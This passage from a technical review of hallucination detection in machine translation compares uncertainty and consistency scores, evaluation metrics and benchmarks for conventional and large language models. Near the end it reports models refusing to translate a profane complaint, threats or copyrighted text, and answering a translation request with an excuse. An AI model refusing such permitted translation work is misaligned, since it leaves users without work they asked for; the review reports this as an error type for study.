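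The model had translated these sentences reasonably well before the insertion, so a translation can be correct even if changing the source disrupts it. A detector that altered the source and checked whether the translation changed could wrongly flag unusual sentences whose translations the model had memorised correctly. MC dropout and sampling don't alter the source, so they may not have this problem.

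Guerreiro and colleagues added misspellings, stray tokens and capitalization errors to English sources, and found that sampling again reversed the vast majority of ChatGPT's resulting hallucinations. Many of these hallucinations were in the wrong language or were failed attempts to translate, unlike those of conventional models, which are fluent but detached from the source.

Xu and colleagues used induced hallucinations to study what happens inside the model. They made similar changes to 50,000 English sentences and kept the cases where the original Chinese translation was reasonable and the new one shared almost no words with it, which gave them 2,200 pairs of a normal translation and a hallucination. They then estimated how much each source token contributed to each output token.

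Contrary to what they expected from earlier work, the source as a whole contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations. What distinguished the hallucinations was that the contribution came from a few source tokens and hardly changed as the output progressed. In a normal translation, the model draws on different source words as it moves through the sentence. If $r_t$ lists the contributions of all source tokens at step $t$ of an output of $T$ tokens, the simplest version of their measure is

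$$s_1 = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(r_t, r_{t+1})$$

which is close to 1 when the pattern stays the same. Other versions first average the contributions over several neighbouring steps.

They trained a tiny classifier on these features, using about 1,000 induced examples, and tested it on unaltered sentences. The test sets were 408 English–Chinese translations of TED talks and 423 German–English translations of European Union law, which bilingual annotators had labelled. Detached hallucinations made up 27% and 45% of them. These are the AUROCs:

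| Detector | English–Chinese | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Source-contribution classifier | 96.5 | 91.4 |
| COMET-QE | 89.4 | 82.4 |
| LASER | 75.3 | 89.5 |
| XLM-R, trained on artificial errors | 93.3 | 45.6 |
| Translation model's probability | 49.8 | 37.7 |

What the researchers learned from induced hallucinations carried over to natural ones in this case, but not for XLM-R. They trained that model on mismatched and damaged sentence pairs, and it performed below chance on the legal texts.

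The result for the model's own probability is the strongest evidence so far against probability-based detection in a high-resource language. Seq-Logprob had an AUROC of about 83 on LfaN-Hall, also for German–English. Repetition is one likely reason for the difference. A simple rule that looks for repeated phrases caught 59% of the German–English hallucinations and 71% of the English–Chinese ones, and Seq-Logprob was already weakest on oscillatory hallucinations. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the model gave low probabilities to correct translations with rare words, which are frequent in legal texts, and high probabilities to hallucinations made of common words. They don't mention averaging the score over length, so it may also have penalised long translations.

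The probability threshold that the researchers set on induced hallucinations also transferred poorly to natural ones. It caught 92% of natural hallucinations in English–Chinese but only 3% in German–English. In each language pair, about two thirds of the translations it flagged were false alarms.

### Detector rankings on natural and induced hallucinations

The HalOmi paper directly tests whether detectors rank in the same order on induced hallucinations as on natural ones. Dale and colleagues altered NLLB by multiplying by 0.3 the output of every layer that passes information from the source to the translation. The altered model still wrote fluent text but produced more hallucinations and omissions. Annotators labelled its translations by the same rules as the natural ones. The table gives the HalOmi ranking score, averaged over all translation directions. For the matched columns, the researchers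 selected subsets with equal numbers of each type of error from each direction and text source.

| Detector | Natural | Induced | Natural, matched | Induced, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| COMET-QE | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Seq-Logprob detects natural hallucinations better than ALTI but induced ones worse. Matching the subsets doesn't change this, so a different mix of errors doesn't fully explain the reversal. Testing only the altered model would therefore have led researchers to choose the wrong internal detector for the real one.

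The alteration probably favours ALTI because it weakens the source's influence, which is almost exactly what ALTI measures. Natural hallucinations can have other causes, such as an unusual input or a memorised phrase. More generally, inducing a hallucination means choosing its cause, which gives an advantage to detectors sensitive to that cause.

Studies that perturb the source can also label hallucinations differently, since they usually count any collapse in word overlap as one. In the multilingual study, Guerreiro and colleagues found that their detectors for natural hallucinations would also flag more than 85% of such cases. The rest were usually serious mistranslations, copies of the source, or text in the wrong language, which most definitions of hallucination exclude.

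None of these comparisons includes an agreement score, and an altered model would be an especially poor way to test one. Alternatives from the altered model would all be affected by its damaged link to the source, and might all be hallucinations too. Most alternatives from the original model would be good translations that differ from the hallucination, which would make detection far too easy. For a natural hallucination, there is no undamaged model to compare against, so its stability has to be measured on the model that produced it.

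## Language models on translation tasks scored by automatic metrics

Nearly all the human hallucination labels described so far are for outputs of conventional translation models. To test uncertainty scores on large language models, researchers usually use an automatic metric instead of human annotators. They have a language model translate sentences from one of the WMT competitions, score each output against a reference translation with the metric, and check how well an uncertainty score identifies the outputs with the lowest metric scores.

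Because nobody has to read the translations, one study can compare dozens of scores from both families on the same outputs. However, the labels measure general quality, as human ratings do, and also contain the metric's mistakes.

### The prediction rejection ratio

Most of these studies report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Discarding the translations with the highest uncertainty, perhaps by sending them to a human translator, raises the average quality of the rest if the uncertainty score is informative. PRR compares this rise with the largest one that any ordering of the translations could produce.

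Take four translations with these invented values:

| Translation | Quality | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Discarding by uncertainty score removes C first, then D, then B. The best order would start with D. Random discarding leaves the expected average at 0.65 no matter how many translations are removed.

| Number discarded | Average quality left, by uncertainty | Best order | Random order |
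|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.767 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.650 |

If AUC is the area under each curve of average quality, then

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{best}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

With so few translations, adding up the rows is close enough. The gains over random order are 0.467 for the uncertainty score and 0.567 for the best order, so PRR is 0.82. PRR is 1 for a perfect ordering, about 0 for a useless one, and negative for one worse than random. The translation results below count gains only until half the outputs have been discarded, since few users would discard more. In the example, the gains up to that point are 0.217 and 0.317, so PRR is 0.68. Other studies, including the one by Agnimo and colleagues, use the whole curve,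 so PRR figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Unlike AUROC, PRR does not require a threshold between good and bad translations, but it gives very little weight to rare failures. Suppose 1% of translations are hallucinations with a quality of 0.45, and the rest are spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.95. A detector that ranks the ordinary translations perfectly but rates every hallucination as safe has a PRR of 0.83. A detector that ranks every hallucination as most suspect but orders the rest at random has a PRR of 0.14.

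### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. They tested 28 scores on Stable LM 2 (12 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B, using versions that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model translated 2,000 French–English sentences from WMT14 and 2,000 German–English sentences from WMT19. They measured translation quality with COMET and with AlignScore, a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another.

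The scores include sequence probability, which is the product of the token probabilities without division by length, and word overlap, which is the average similarity over all pairs of samples. D-Lex-Sim computes the same kind of average, but it uses dropout instead of random sampling and METEOR instead of ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest shared sequence of words.

Graph-based scores treat the samples as points joined by links of different strength. The most successful of them uses an entailment model to estimate how far samples $i$ and $j$ imply each other, and averages the two directions to get a link strength $S_{ij}$. With $K$ samples, the score is

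$$U_{\text{graph}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} S_{ij}$$

So despite its name, it is average disagreement, measured by entailment instead of shared words. SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", combines the two families. It gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning, and it raises a sample's probability when other probable samples resemble it.

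The table gives PRR with COMET as the label, and in the last column the average with AlignScore instead:

| Score | Stable LM, French | Stable LM, German | Mistral, French | Mistral, German | COMET average | AlignScore average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Average token entropy | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
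| Word overlap | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Graph-based, entailment | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| SAR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

When COMET scores the translations, neither family of methods does best on both models. SAR does best on Stable LM, though sequence probability ties with it for German. Average token entropy does best on Mistral and needs only one run of the model. In an older English–German test by Malinin and Gales, which used BLEU as the label and combined ten conventional models, token entropy did much worse than log-probability.

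Semantic entropy groups sampled translations by meaning, but the grouping helps little. Its PRR averages 0.37, compared with 0.35 for entropy over whole translations without grouping. The number of groups is almost useless as an uncertainty measure, with a PRR between 0.01 and 0.07.

With AlignScore as the label, the order changes completely. The graph-based score moves from last in the table to first, with more than double the average PRR of most of the others. The outputs and uncertainty scores are the same, so the change must come from the label.

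### The contrast with question answering

The benchmark ran the same scores on four sets of questions: CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation), TriviaQA (trivia), MMLU (multiple choice) and GSM8k (school mathematics). These figures are averages over the two models:

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
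| Average token entropy | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Word overlap | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Graph-based, entailment | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

The graph-based score leads on the two sets with free-form answers, and sequence probability leads on multiple choice, where samples have little room to differ. The labels come from AlignScore for CoQA and TriviaQA and from accuracy for the other two sets. Because the labels differ as well as the tasks, these results don't establish that measuring agreement in meaning works well for short answers and poorly for translation.

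The benchmark uses AlignScore as the label for ten combinations of model and dataset across translation and summarisation. The graph-based score comes within 0.02 of the best result in all ten. In each of the ten combinations with another label (accuracy, COMET or ROUGE-L), it trails the best result by at least 0.07.

The likely reason is that AlignScore and the entailment model measure much the same thing. If both penalise a missing detail or a changed number, they will mark the same outputs as bad, whether or not a translator would. Alternatively, entailment may detect errors of meaning that COMET does not penalise, in which case AlignScore would be the better label. Human ratings of the same outputs could show which explanation is right, but the benchmark has none for translation.

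Pointwise mutual information averages HalOmi's contrastive log-probability over a translation, so it measures how much the source changed the model's predictions. Its PRR under COMET is only 0.01 to 0.08, which also shows that measuring translation quality is very different from detecting detachment from the source. A mistranslated name, for example, depends on the source just as a correct one does. The score could still be useful for finding outputs that ignore the source, but COMET labels would hardly show this.

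Vashurin and colleagues recommend sample-based scores for longer outputs, based partly on results that pool all the tasks and group the outputs by length. For outputs of 86 to 210 characters, the graph-based score reaches a PRR of 0.77 or 0.78, against 0.54 or less for sequence probability. On the individual translation and summarisation sets, however, its PRR never exceeds 0.31 with the same label. Pooling probably explains the difference. The models' summaries had an average AlignScore of at most 0.07 and their translations at least 0.81, so a score can do very well on the mixture just by being higher for summaries. The pooled figures are therefore poor evidence that the score can identify unreliable translations.

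### Combining confidence with consistency

SAR's good results suggest that probabilities and agreement contain different information. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, combine the two more simply, starting from minimum Bayes risk. This is originally a method for choosing a translation. It treats the model's possible outputs as if each might be the right one, and picks the candidate with the lowest expected loss. If $r(y, y')$ is the loss from delivering $y$ when $y'$ was right, the risk is

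$$R(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y, y')\big]$$

The same quantity can serve as an uncertainty score for a translation that the model has already delivered. Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, had used a version of it to decide when a model should abstain. Different losses lead to different scores:

1. If the loss is 1 whenever $y'$ differs from $y$ at all, the risk is $1 - p(y \mid x)$, which ranks translations by sequence probability. A perfect paraphrase counts as a total failure.
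2. If the loss is $1 - s(y, y')$, where $s$ is a similarity between 0 and 1, the risk is the expected dissimilarity. With $M$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(M)}$, the estimate is the average of $1 - s(y, y^{(i)})$. This is MC-DSim turned upside down, with random samples in place of dropout.
3. CoCoA multiplies the second loss by an uncertainty $u(y \mid x)$ computed from the token probabilities. Since $u$ does not depend on $y'$, it comes out of the expectation:

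$$U_{\text{CoCoA}}(y \mid x) = u(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\big)$$

For $u$, the researchers tried the negative log-probability of the whole output, the negative Seq-Logprob and the average token entropy. Suppose two translations both have a Seq-Logprob of −0.5, but their average similarities to the samples are 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying the negative Seq-Logprob by one minus the average similarity gives combined scores of 0.05 and 0.30. The theory explains what each factor measures but doesn't require multiplying them, which is a choice of loss that experiments have to justify.

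The experiments used the same two translation datasets as LM-Polygraph, with COMET as the label. These are average PRRs:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 0.421 | 0.392 | 0.416 |
| Sequence probability | 0.399 | 0.383 | 0.356 |
| Sequence probability × consistency | 0.519 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.386 | 0.427 | 0.450 |
| Seq-Logprob × consistency | 0.481 | 0.472 | 0.508 |
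| Average token entropy | 0.382 | 0.438 | 0.473 |
| Token entropy × consistency | 0.478 | 0.469 | 0.508 |
| SAR | 0.455 | 0.435 | 0.458 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.343 | 0.327 | 0.348 |

Every combination beats both of its parts on every model, by 0.03 to 0.11 over the better part. Consistency alone beats Seq-Logprob only on Llama. So for these models, sampling is useful more because agreement adds information to the probabilities than because agreement is the better signal.

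The size of the gain depends heavily on the similarity measure. Averaged over the three models, sequence probability alone has a PRR of 0.38. Adding consistency leaves the PRR at 0.38 when AlignScore measures similarity, but raises it to 0.41 with an entailment model, 0.46 with ROUGE-L and 0.51 with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two sentences together and rates their similarity. Word overlap again does better than entailment when COMET is the label. All these translations are into English, where similarity models work best, so the gain could be smaller for a target language such as Yoruba.

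The CoCoA paper also compares multiplication with addition, and finds addition worse. For sequence probability, this is mostly because the two terms differ in scale. The negative log-probability of a thirty-token sentence can easily be 10 or 20, while the consistency term is at most 1, so the sum ranks translations almost exactly as sequence probability alone does. For Seq-Logprob, whose values are similar in size to the consistency term, addition works nearly as well as multiplication.

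Comparing the samples with the delivered translation worked slightly better than comparing them with one another. The difference was 0.007 to 0.022 when the comparison was combined with sequence probability. Cheng and Vlachos found a small difference in the opposite direction, so this choice probably matters little for quality.

Multiplying the two signals can miss hallucinations, which these averages would not reveal. A hallucination that recurs in every sample has a consistency term of 0, so its combined score is 0 however improbable its tokens are. A fluent hallucination with very high token probabilities gets a low score even if no sample resembles it. The product is high only when both signals are high, so multiplying reduces false alarms but also misses hallucinations that either signal misses. A weighted sum such as STARE can flag a hallucination when only one signal is strong.

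### Avoiding the extra samples

A variant called CoCoA Light replaces sampling with a small neural network that predicts the consistency term from the language model's middle-layer hidden states. The network learns from sentences without quality labels, and once it is trained, the language model only has to translate each sentence once. With Seq-Logprob or token entropy, CoCoA Light had a slightly higher PRR on translation than the version with real samples, on all three models. For token entropy on Falcon, its PRR was 0.533, compared with 0.508 for the version with real samples.

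A consistency score computed from a few samples varies by chance, so a network trained to approximate the score can outperform it. Training on many sentences may average out some of this noise, and the network may also pick up signs of difficulty in the hidden states that the samples don't show.

Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, take the alternatives from beam search instead of random sampling. This looks attractive for translation because systems that use beam search already produce several candidates. The method weights each candidate by its share of the candidates' total probability. The researchers prove that its error is smaller than the expected error of random sampling if the $M$ candidates together account for more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the model's probability, which is 84% for ten candidates.

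In tests on six question-answering datasets, the method improved on sampling. But only about 2% of trivia answers with six tokens or more met the 84% condition, compared with 41% of the shortest. Ten candidates for a thirty-token translation would fall far short of it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still help with sentences of that length, though the proof doesn't cover them.

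### Pairwise similarity instead of groups

*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) finds that semantic entropy sorts samples into more groups when the outputs are longer. On one set of questions, the rank correlation between output length and the number of groups was 0.83. When all ten samples are in separate groups, discrete semantic entropy equals $\log 10$, or 2.30, whether the samples differ in one detail or have nothing in common. The version that uses probabilities is then close to ordinary entropy, which is consistent with the tiny gain from grouping in LM-Polygraph.

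Their alternative, semantic nearest neighbour entropy (SNNE), has no groups. For samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$ and a similarity $f$, it is

$$\text{SNNE}(x) = -\frac{\log Z_1 + \dots + \log Z_n}{n}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(y_i,\, y_j)/\tau}$$

The exponential gives close neighbours more weight than distant ones, and a smaller $\tau$ strengthens this effect. One odd sample therefore distorts the result less than it would distort a plain average. The formula closely resembles the similarity-sensitive entropy of Cheng and Vlachos, who raise similarities to a power for much the same purpose.

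Suppose three samples each belong to a different group, so discrete semantic entropy is $\log 3 = 1.10$. Let each sample have a similarity of 1 with itself, and let $\tau = 1$. If the similarity between every two samples is 0.9, each $Z_i$ is $e^1 + 2e^{0.9} = 7.64$ and SNNE is −2.03. If it is 0.1, each $Z_i$ is 4.93 and SNNE is −1.60. The negative values don't matter, since detection only requires the second case to score higher.

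Discrete semantic entropy is the special case in which $\exp(f/\tau)$ is $1/n$ for two samples in the same group and 0 otherwise. $Z_i$ is then $|C|/n$ for a sample $y_i$ in a group of size $|C|$, and averaging $-\log Z_i$ over all samples gives the entropy of the groups. A second version, which weights the samples by probability, generalises ordinary semantic entropy in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues tested SNNE with the small language model Phi-3-mini on French–English and German–English translation and on two summarisation datasets. SNNE had a higher average PRR than semantic entropy and the other baselines. Among scores that use only the text of the samples, word overlap came second, although it did much worse on question answering. They suggest that in very long outputs, the number of shared words is a good indicator of shared meaning. Word overlap also takes far less computation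 than entailment.

### Biases that scores and labels can share

An uncertainty score can appear to predict quality because both it and the quality metric depend on something else, most obviously length. If length explains half the variance of an uncertainty score and half the variance of a metric's penalties, the two will have a correlation of 0.5 even if the rest of their variance is unrelated noise. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) argues that such spurious interactions with response length bias comparisons between uncertainty scores and quality metrics.

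Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, measured how uncertainty scores and quality metrics change with output length when Llama 3.1 8B translates WMT sentences. Scores from three neural quality metrics, COMET, XCOMET and MetricX, hardly changed with length, and most of their trends were not statistically significant. A translation's length depends mainly on the length of its source, so a longer translation is not necessarily worse.

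The uncertainty scores did change with length. Sequence probability makes long translations look riskier, while Seq-Logprob and average token entropy make them look safer, even though dividing by length is supposed to remove the bias. The one-word translation "Kemet." in HalOmi is an extreme case of the same effect. When COMET is the label, this length bias makes the scores look worse than they need to.

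The remedy is to fit a straight line through the uncertainty scores as a function of length and keep only the distance from the line:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Suppose the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.9 for five tokens and 0.5 for twenty-five. A five-token translation with a score of 0.8 is then less risky than expected, at −0.1, and a twenty-five-token translation with a score of 0.7 is more so, at +0.2. The correction reverses their order. It needs no quality labels for translation, and the UNCERTAINTY-LINE paper reports consistent improvements in translation, summarisation and mathematics. It might be less reliable for inputs like "Kemet.", since a line fitted to full sentences may not hold for a single word.

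Wording is harder to rule out as a shared bias. Metrics that count shared word sequences can give a high score to an output that differs from the reference only by a "not". COMET is less crude, but it still compares the output with one reference. An unusual but correct translation might therefore score low, have low token probabilities and bear little resemblance to the samples, in which case all three measures would wrongly indicate an error. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

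The choice of label can greatly affect how well an uncertainty score appears to perform. In LM-Polygraph's summarisation test with Stable LM, conditional pointwise mutual information had a PRR of 0.61 with ROUGE-L as the label, more than twice that of any other score, but only 0.04 with AlignScore. Liang and colleagues note that papers on uncertainty often don't state their criterion for correctness, and that researchers then compare results based on different criteria.

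### Low metric scores and hallucinations

Even an unbiased quality metric would not identify which outputs are hallucinations. The two models in LM-Polygraph translated well, with average COMET scores between 0.86 and 0.88, and both test sets pair English with a high-resource language. If hallucinations were as rare as the 0.2% to 2% found in earlier studies of familiar text, each set of 2,000 translations would contain between 4 and 40. Most of the differences in PRR must therefore come from ordinary errors and from how polished the acceptable translations are.

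COMET is also far from a perfect hallucination detector, though it fails less badly than COMET-QE. On LfaN-Hall, its AUROC only equalled that of Seq-Logprob. An uncertainty score that reproduced COMET exactly would have a PRR of 1 in these benchmarks, but it would rank hallucinations on LfaN-Hall no better than Seq-Logprob.

Conversely, a detector that finds detached translations but not ordinary errors, as Seq-Logprob did on LfaN-Hall, would have a mediocre PRR on a test set with few hallucinations. A researcher choosing by PRR might discard it.

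## Hallucinations in translations by large language models

The models behind LfaN-Hall and HalOmi are translation-only models with 77 million and 600 million parameters, respectively. Large language models are much bigger, learn mainly from ordinary text instead of pairs of translations, and translate when prompted. They rarely hallucinate in high-resource languages, and many of their hallucinations look different from the German–English ones. There is very little direct evidence on whether uncertainty-based detectors would catch them.

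### Wrong languages, refusals and small additions

In their 2023 study of multilingual models, Guerreiro and colleagues made an early comparison. They translated English sentences into 31 languages with ChatGPT and four conventional models, then did so again after adding misspellings and other small errors to the English. They counted a hallucination when the original translation was reasonable but the new one shared almost no wording with the reference. In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues gave these average rates:

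| Model | Low-resource (7 languages) | Mid-resource (19) | High-resource (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 (330 million parameters) | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| M2M (418 million) | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M (1.2 billion) | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M (12 billion) | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

The conventional models hallucinated most in low-resource languages, but ChatGPT hallucinated most in mid-resource languages. GPT-4, added in the final version of the paper, hallucinated in fewer languages than the other models. The test used only the 20% of sentences that the models had translated best, about 400 per language, so the rates depend on very few cases.

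The GPT models' hallucinations included output in the wrong language, extra text and failed attempts to translate. One output was an explanation that the sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese because it was in English.

Wu and colleagues, at Alibaba, sort such failures into four types. Untranslated content and the wrong target language are failures to follow the instruction, while extraneous additions and repetition are departures from the source. In one example of an addition, a sentence about getting a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs became a Chinese sentence about buying the box on Tmall, a shopping site. The scheme has no separate type for a translation wholly unrelated to its source, like the one about hotel staff.

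The Tmall translation is correct apart from one phrase. HalOmi would count it as a hallucination, but LfaN-Hall probably would not. It is also a hard case for Seq-Logprob, which averages over the whole sentence.

Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, found even smaller additions at Language Weaver, a commercial translation provider. An English sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" came out in Dutch with "North Korea's" in place of "its". They call this a minimally detached overgeneration, meaning fluent, largely correct output with only a couple of words not in the source. In their first experiments, LaBSE was inadequate for finding such additions, although it was the best single detector on LfaN-Hall. Adding one plausible name hardly changes a sentence's meaning, so the sentence's embedding hardly changes either.

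Some additions are part of good translation. A human translator may spell out an acronym that foreign readers would not know, and a language model may do the same. A detector that flags every word unsupported by the source would penalise such additions.

Vasileva and Sim also collected outputs that a reader can easily spot. One model's response to a request to translate "1/3" into Japanese was that it needed no translation, followed by a Japanese version. Another model's response was an apology for not translating a complaint about OneDrive because of its profanity. Refusals also occurred with threats and copyrighted material. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) also counts refusals and output in the wrong language as hallucinations, so a hallucination rate for language models can include many errors that the older studies left out.

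Language models still produce fully detached translations. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) includes a preliminary look at language models translating into English from African languages with very little text available. For Dinka and Kanuri, hallucinations were common, and models often hallucinated their entire output for a set of medical conversations. Some translations were random, others were on the right topic but unrelated to the sentence, and others added invented content to a real translation. Many had religious themes, and a few were built around one key word from the source. Some contained racist or violent text or misinformation.

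These outputs resemble the ones in LfaN-Hall and the low-resource part of HalOmi much more than a stray "on Tmall" does, so the older findings are most likely to carry over here. The recurring religious themes could inflate agreement scores that compare wording, since samples that repeat the same stock phrases would look consistent.

### How often language models hallucinate

To build the benchmark HalloMTBench, Wu and colleagues took 370,000 source sentences from WMT24 and a web collection called HPLT for each of 11 translation directions from English into high-resource languages. Four models (Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) translated all 4.07 million sentences. Three other language models judged the 16 million outputs, and any output that at least two of them labelled a hallucination became a candidate. Five professional linguists then checked and classified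 the candidates, with a kappa of at least 0.8 between annotators.

The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one for every 3,000 translations. The true rate could be higher, because the linguists never saw hallucinations that the judges missed. The rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for sources under 50 characters, lowest for those between 100 and 499 characters, and higher again for longer texts. Seq-Logprob gives very poor scores to short correct translations like "Kemet.", so it may raise the most false alarms on short inputs, where hallucinations are most common.

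The type of error depended heavily on the model. Additions made up 68.8% of Qwen3-Max's hallucinations, while about two thirds of those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language. The number of hallucinations also varied by target language, with 1,025 in Portuguese and only 51 in Chinese.

Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the sources in the benchmark, and report far higher rates:

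| Model | Hallucination rate on the benchmark |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.19% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.53% |
| GPT-4o | 33.61% |
| Seed-X-PPO-7B | 83.99% |

Every source in the benchmark had already caused one of the four original models to hallucinate, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The paper gives the top of the range as nearly 58%, which contradicts its own figure for Seed-X. The ranking is also uncertain, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were two of the three judges and may have rated their own output too leniently.

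The judges agreed with the linguists on 93.7% of additions and on nearly all other types. But this check covered only confirmed hallucinations, all of which the same judges had originally flagged by vote, so it does not measure how often they flag good translations.

The high rates show that different models fail on the same sentences. GPT-4o was not one of the four models that produced the benchmark, yet it hallucinated on a third of the sources. If models failed independently, its rate on these sources would be close to its rate on ordinary text. A second model is therefore a less reliable check than its overall accuracy suggests. However, two models can still hallucinate different translations of the same sentence, and comparing them can then reveal the problem.

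Wu and colleagues report that leading language models had hallucination rates near zero on older datasets, including LfaN-Hall and HalOmi. The labels in those datasets remain valid for the translations they describe, but translating the source sentences with these models now yields few hallucinations to study.

In their 2023 study, Guerreiro and colleagues measured hallucination rates on unaltered text only for the conventional models. They left out the GPT models because their main detector, ALTI+, needs access to a model's internals. The largest M2M model had an average hallucination rate of 11.2% in low-resource directions to and from English, 0.03% in mid-resource ones and zero in high-resource ones.

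Training can reduce the rate further. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* reports that fine-tuning on pairs of good and hallucinated translations cut hallucinations by an average of 96% across five language pairs, and by 89% for three target languages not included in the fine-tuning. According to Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation*, the researchers linked hallucinations to features of the source text such as quotations, web addresses and words in capitals. It is unclear whether the few hallucinations that remain after such training would still have low probabilities.

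### Which detectors these studies tested

None of the results above involves a score for uncertainty or for agreement among samples. Wu and colleagues relied on prompted judges and linguists. Vasileva and Sim tried two detectors: a quality estimation model further trained on artificial additions, and a word aligner that flags two or three consecutive translated words with no match in the source. The analysis of Dinka and Kanuri was qualitative. The baselines Chatterjee and colleagues name for HAT include neither kind of score.

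Guerreiro and colleagues came closest to testing sampling when they found that sampling again reversed most of the GPT models' hallucinations, but the conditions were favourable. The models could translate the sentences well until a word was misspelled. The researchers also used the interface's default settings, under which the original output was a random draw, so some of the hallucinations may have been unlucky draws that further sampling would correct.

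Wu and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable token at every step, so the hallucinations in their benchmark did not come from random sampling. Many might well recur across samples, and agreement scores would then miss them. The source sentences and outputs are public, so researchers could test this on any of the models still available. They would have to add correct translations, since the benchmark contains only hallucinations.

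### The SHROOM shared task

*SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Mickus, Zosa and colleagues, 2024) describes SHROOM, a competition in which 42 teams tried to detect hallucinations. The competition included translations, and some teams used SelfCheckGPT. It is still not the missing test, because the translations came from NLLB and other dedicated translation models rather than large language models, and the competition did not rank detectors separately on translation.

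The dataset has 4,000 outputs, all in English: 1,500 translations, 1,500 dictionary definitions written by a model, and 1,000 paraphrases. There were two tracks, model-aware and model-agnostic, each mixing all three tasks. Only in the model-aware track were teams told which model had produced each output and able to run it themselves. NLLB produced the translations in that track from low-resource languages, and the organisers picked fluent ones by hand.

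Five paid annotators per item judged whether the output contained only information supported by a reference, which for translations was a correct English version. They had to be fluent in English but did not need to know the source language. The majority decided the label, and the annotators split three to two on about 30% of items. This definition of hallucination is broad. The guidelines count "Why is everyone okay?" as a hallucination if the reference is "Why is everyone laughing?", though it might only be a one-word mistranslation.

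The baseline took a prompt from SelfCheckGPT and asked Mistral 7B whether the reference supported the output. It did not use any samples. The table compares it with some of the entries, by accuracy over all three tasks:

| Entry | Method | Model-agnostic | Model-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halu-NLP | Prompts, a SelfCheckGPT variant and a trained detector | 0.847 (1st) | 0.806 (2nd) |
| HIT-MI&T Lab | Fine-tuned models, combined | 0.831 (3rd) | 0.805 (5th) |
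| SHROOM-INDElab | GPT judge, shown a few examples | 0.829 (4th) | 0.802 (6th) |
| HaRMoNEE | Fine-tuned classifier; prompted judge in the model-aware track | 0.814 (10th) | 0.813 (1st) |
| Team CentreBack | SelfCheckGPT's entailment score | 0.792 (15th) | 0.789 (12th) |
| NU-RU | Sentence similarity, or a GPT-3.5 judge asked five times | 0.728 (30th) | 0.768 (21st) |
| Baseline | Mistral judge | 0.697 | 0.745 |
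| Always "not a hallucination" | – | 0.593 | 0.633 |

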